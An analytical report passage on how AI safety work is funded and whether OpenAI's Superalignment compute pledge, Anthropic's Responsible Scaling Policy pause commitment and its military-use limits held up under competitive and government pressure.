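Governments pay for some testing. NIST, the US standards agency, has published an evaluation by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation of a Kimi model that preceded K3, including the model's performance on hacking tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes later results for K3 and a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute had earlier estimated that open models were four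 to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. As that gap narrows, a small developer has less reason to assume that its open model is too weak to need testing. But it can't count on a government to do the testing, because public testers have limited time and will look at the strongest models first.

Public compute can be worth far more than a grant. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* reports that the Swiss AI Initiative, which includes Apertus, received 10 million chip-hours a year on the national supercomputer. At $3 an hour, that compute is worth $30 million, ten times EleutherAI's whole budget. Deep Ignorance also depended on gifts of compute. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips on which EleutherAI developed its filters, and the team ran its attacks on a British university supercomputer.

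Few of these arrangements are permanent. ROOST started with about $27 million, meant to cover its first four years. Meta and CoreWeave can stop giving at any time. Developers can keep the copies of Llama Guard they have already downloaded, but an old safeguard becomes less effective as attackers find new tricks, and someone has to pay to update it.

Swiss public support looks steadier, since the Apertus team plans a second major version in 2027, but that support depends on politics. The project's community lead acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about how much of the country's public compute Apertus should get. SwissCommunity's *Apertus Switzerland offers the world a Romansh speaking AI model* quotes the journalist François Pilet, who complained that the federal universities had spent ten million francs on Apertus while tripling fees for foreign students. An independent endowment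 like Ai2's is safer from such disputes, but few founders have $125 million to give.

### Competition for staff and donors

Small developers lose their best researchers most easily. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired people away from EleutherAI at three or four times their pay. OpenAI and Anthropic are themselves mission-driven developers, so recruits may not feel that they are giving up the cause.

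Suppose a charity with a $3 million budget pays five researchers $150,000 each, and a company offers them all $450,000. Matching the offers would cost the charity another $1.5 million a year, half its budget. It can appeal to its mission instead, as OpenAI did in 2015 and Ai2 does now. Schmitt says this "only goes so far", and it is presumably less effective when the rival also has a safety mission.

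A researcher's move to an AI company isn't always a loss for safety. Someone who joins Anthropic's safety team will have more chips and can study models that outsiders aren't allowed to see. The move does hurt safety if the researcher ends up making models more capable, or if nobody else was doing the work they left. Outside researchers can also criticise a company more freely than its employees can. Biderman wants some experts to study AI and promote access to it without a financial interest in its commercial success.

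Charities also compete with companies for donors. EleutherAI's supporters include Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. In 2024, Omidyar also bought a stake in Anthropic, aiming to hold the company to its ethical commitments. A million dollars would fund EleutherAI for four months but buy only about nine hours of Anthropic's safety compute. The stake might still do more good if it gave Omidyar some influence over a frontier company, but small shareholders have little say under the voting rules described earlier.

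OpenAI's history has made fundraising harder for the charities that came after it. Biderman says foundations now ask her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" EleutherAI turned down $100 million, which is about as convincing an answer as a laboratory can give, but doing so left it with a budget of less than $3 million and staff whom richer developers could easily hire away.

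## Whether promised safety budgets and rules have survived pressure

The foundations that ask Biderman about "pulling an OpenAI" want to know whether a laboratory will keep its promises once they become expensive. Past conduct gives some indication, and there is a fair amount of evidence about what OpenAI and Anthropic did when their public promises became awkward to keep.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

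In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

The phrase "secured to date" fairly clearly excludes chips OpenAI bought later, but the amount per year is unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never learned how to calculate it. One person familiar with the team's work listed three possible readings, which the table applies to an imaginary company that had 10,000 chips in July 2023.

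| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% every year | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1–2% at first, the rest in the last year | 100–200 | 100–200 | 100–200 | 1,400–1,700 |

The top row gives safety researchers four times as much compute in total as either of the others.

Six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. That alone doesn't prove OpenAI broke its promise, because the team lasted only ten months and two of the three readings of the promise allow a slow start. OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The sources said senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests even though it was far below its promised share, which is stronger evidence of a broken promise. The team published a paper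 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said it had to give up more ambitious ideas for lack of compute.

Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, who then returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to get chips for it. After Leike left, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other groups.

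One of OpenAI's two explanations for this concerns how it organises research. The company said it was folding the researchers into its wider research arm, and Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that safety work would now rely more on rigorous testing of models under development. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who sit beside the people training a model may find it easier to change how it is trained. But once they are spread across the company, outsiders have no team budget to compare with the pledge.

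The other explanation is that the compute was meant for safety work across the company. OpenAI told a group of US senators in 2024 that this had always been its intention and that it was still keeping its promise. In the original announcement, OpenAI said it expected "many teams to contribute", which partly supports this. However, it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and described safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as additional. On that wording, OpenAI can fairly count other teams' research on controlling far more capable AI toward the promise, but not its ordinary product safety work.

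According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the Superalignment team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. Most people who read the pledge in 2023 would have expected far more. But if the New Yorker measured that share against OpenAI's July 2023 compute stock, the figure is consistent with the early years in the bottom row of the table.

OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the pledge, and by then this will be very cheap. If its compute has quadrupled every year, as Epoch AI estimates for recent years, then its average stock in the fourth year will be about 139 times what it had in July 2023. The most generous reading promises 20% of the 2023 stock for four years, or 0.8 of that stock for one year. OpenAI could therefore supply the whole amount in the fourth year alone with

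0.8 / 139 ≈ 0.6% of its compute.

It may well keep its promise as worded, even though it gave the original team almost nothing. Chips delivered later would do little for the people who needed them in 2023, and if Gan is right that early safety work protects against more of the danger, the delay itself did harm.

OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, but OpenAI has given outsiders little reason to be confident that the work continues. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 and its expensive new monitoring system show that it still spends on mitigation. Most of that spending has recently gone to the dangers of its existing models, as Altman and Brockman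 said it would.

An older promise, the "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, committed the company to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely and to give that rival its resources. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, had pushed for the clause. According to his private notes, which the New Yorker obtained, he learned as OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft was closing that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor, so his notes are not a neutral source. If they are accurate, OpenAI kept the promise in its charter but gave Microsoft the power to block it.

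### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic promised to follow a rule but did not commit a budget. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place. According to the original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind. Williams and Freund describe the rule as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

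The rule seems to have made Anthropic spend money. Anthropic says it built its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons to comply with the third safety level, which it put into effect in May 2025. The first version was expensive to run, and a company with no such rule might easily have waited for the later, cheaper version.

Anthropic also loosened the rule several times. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days later than its policy allowed, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

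On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives plausible reasons for the change: the danger at that level comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and few employees would be able to steal one. But a company that wanted to avoid an expensive security programme could have given the same reasons. The timing adds to this concern, because the third level took effect the same month.

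Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, went much further and dropped the general promise to pause. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". In place of the promise to pause, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

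Anthropic gives three reasons. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't confidently claim they are safe, but passing doesn't show that they are dangerous. Laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are out before the results are in. Second, governments have acted more slowly than the company hoped. Third, it might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND says that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

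All three reflect the worry that a careful developer will pause while careless ones carry on. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company's statement to Business Insider also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

Anthropic concedes in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it did not refuse a pause that it was obliged to make. It removed the obligation beforehand because it expected that pausing would weaken its position in the race too much, as the models of competition described earlier would predict. It was not short of money at the time. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, at a valuation of $380 billion.

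Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Others ask why any company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Anthropic responds that it always described the policy as a living document.

That answer works against the charge of breach, since revising a policy that allows for revision doesn't break it. It is a much weaker defence of the policy's value. People wanted a promise to pause mainly for the moment when pausing would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that moment approached. Still, Anthropic did this openly. It says it considered and rejected keeping the old wording and defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. OpenAI's critics, by contrast, have had to work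 out what its pledge means from anonymous sources and a letter to the Senate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still includes some promises to delay. Version 3.0 has an appendix on competitors that applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, Anthropic will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. The July 2026 edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists this appendix.

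Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. After the near tie with OpenAI in November 2026, Anthropic would have trouble showing a clear lead. The careful developer in the two-firm example held back even in a close race. Anthropic's policy allows it to do the same but doesn't require it to, and version 3.1 made that freedom explicit. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose further changes to the policy, which the board may approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

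When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident in the company's systems, which sounds closer to the old policy. On the same day, he told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 and use the difference to build its models properly (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*).

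The prospectus gave investors a different impression. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will adopt the rest of its pacing proposals only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The two statements are consistent if Anthropic expects to become confident in its models quickly, but they conflict if confidence takes a year and rivals are two months behind. With its six-week pretraining delay and 14-day wait, Anthropic has slowed down on its own slightly more than Mowshowitz's summary suggests. But losing six weeks in a year slows a company only to about 177 miles an hour on Amodei's scale, not to 90. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with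 our lives".

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic kept another promise, although doing so did it some harm. It had loosened its terms of use for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts these events, drawing on the appeals court's opinion.

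| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and demands that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally finds that Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |

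President Trump also said in February that he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The meeting with Hegseth took place on the day version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Within three days, Anthropic gave up one promise because competition might make it too expensive and kept another despite a direct government threat.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. Nolan reported that in August a federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that a month later the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government in a separate challenge. The majority found ample support for the department's view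 that using Claude in its systems, or letting contractors do so, posed a national security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

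Nobody has published a good estimate of the business Anthropic lost. Its lost sales to defence contractors could exceed its lost sales to the government, because contractors can't use Claude in the department's systems either and may find it simpler to use one supplier for everything. Anthropic warns in its filing that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

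Any loss from the dispute is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts. The company's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the designation. If the dispute cost it $500 million a year, that would have been about 0.7% of its annualized third-quarter revenue, and less than it spent on short-term compute in an average two weeks of that quarter.

The refusal may also have won Anthropic some customers and recruits. Anthropic passed OpenAI among Ramp's business customers in April, a few weeks after the designation, but its models were also selling well for other reasons. Ramp's figures don't show how much the refusal contributed, so the growth shows only that Anthropic could afford to refuse.

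Anthropic's decision to refuse the Pentagon is evidence that a mission-driven developer can give up business for its principles when a powerful customer threatens it. It is much weaker evidence that such a developer would keep up its safety research or accept delays under pressure. Refusing didn't require Anthropic to slow its research or divert chips from other work, and a rival that won the contract gained a customer but not a lead of several months in building the next model.

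### What the kept promise had that the others lacked

Four features might make a promise more likely to survive: outsiders can measure whether the company is keeping it, a named person is responsible for it, someone independent checks it, and breaking it carries a penalty. The table compares the promises on these features and includes Anthropic's current policy.

| Promise | Measurable | Named owner | Outside verification | Penalty for breach | Result |
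|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Partly: a percentage, but no published total or yearly amount | Sutskever and Leike, who didn't control the chips | None | None stated | Team got far less than 20%; OpenAI says it is keeping the pledge |
| Anthropic's original promise to pause | Partly: thresholds proved ambiguous | Responsible Scaling Officer | Limited outside input | None stated | Withdrawn before it required a pause |
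| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Reports have deadlines; many goals are loose | The same officer, with the chief executive | Outside review of some risk reports and yearly review of procedure | Mainly bad publicity | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Yes: the contract either contains them or doesn't | Amodei, in practice | The customer and the courts could read the terms | None stated; keeping them brought the penalty | Kept |

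None of the companies had set itself a penalty in advance for breaking its promises. In the Pentagon case, the only immediate punishment was for keeping the promise, so a penalty can't explain why Anthropic kept it, although Amodei may have feared how staff and customers would react if he gave in.

Measurability looks more important. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's wording, anyone who read the contract would have seen the change, and a hostile customer had every reason to announce it. OpenAI's managers could turn down one request for chips after another without deciding to abandon the pledge. Each refusal may have seemed reasonable at the time, since some product team presumably needed the same chips. Spending promises are especially easy to break gradually, because a company can do it through many small decisions that nobody outside sees.

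Making a named person responsible for a safety commitment helped less than one might hope. Sutskever was a founder, a director and the chief scientist, and his team still couldn't get the compute it was promised. The person responsible for the result also needs control over the resource. Anthropic's officer has some of this control on paper, with a say over releases and a duty to see that the policy receives "sufficient resources", although the policy doesn't define how much is sufficient. Sharma suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, but they can't test this at Anthropic until it misses one.

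Anthropic has improved most on outside verification. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve the company's choice of reviewer. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, subject to limits on confidential information. An equivalent arrangement at OpenAI in 2023 would have needed little more than an auditor with access to the chip logs and a figure published every quarter.

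The promise that Anthropic kept was the easiest to observe, but keeping it was probably also the least damaging relative to the company's size. An open-ended pause could have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier, while the Pentagon could take away only some of its customers. With so few cases, the comparison cannot show whether Anthropic kept the promise because it was clearly worded or because keeping it did less damage.

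### What a few famous cases leave out

These cases can't show how often companies break safety promises, because they aren't a random sample. Reporters write about broken promises more than kept ones. Suppose AI companies make 100 safety promises and keep 90. If the press covers half of the broken promises but only one in thirty of the kept ones, readers will hear about five failures and three successes. They may conclude that companies break most of their promises, when the true figure is 10%.

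Anthropic has kept several promises that drew little attention. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. By April it had met two goals from its new safety roadmap, one of which was to start several ambitious research projects on security. A fair count should include these promises, although keeping them required fairly few resources and Anthropic is the source for all of them.

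Secrecy, on the other hand, leads to an undercount of broken promises. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. At the time, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Anthropic now has a policy against agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Without Kahn's sources, the public might still believe that the Superalignment team had received the fifth of computing power it was promised, and other companies may have withheld resources from safety teams whose members kept quiet.

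A better estimate would list all of a company's promises, with the date and cost of each, and check whether the company kept every one. Anthropic's policy calls for a similar check on a smaller scale. About once a year, an outside reviewer is to assess whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether those procedures made its models safer.
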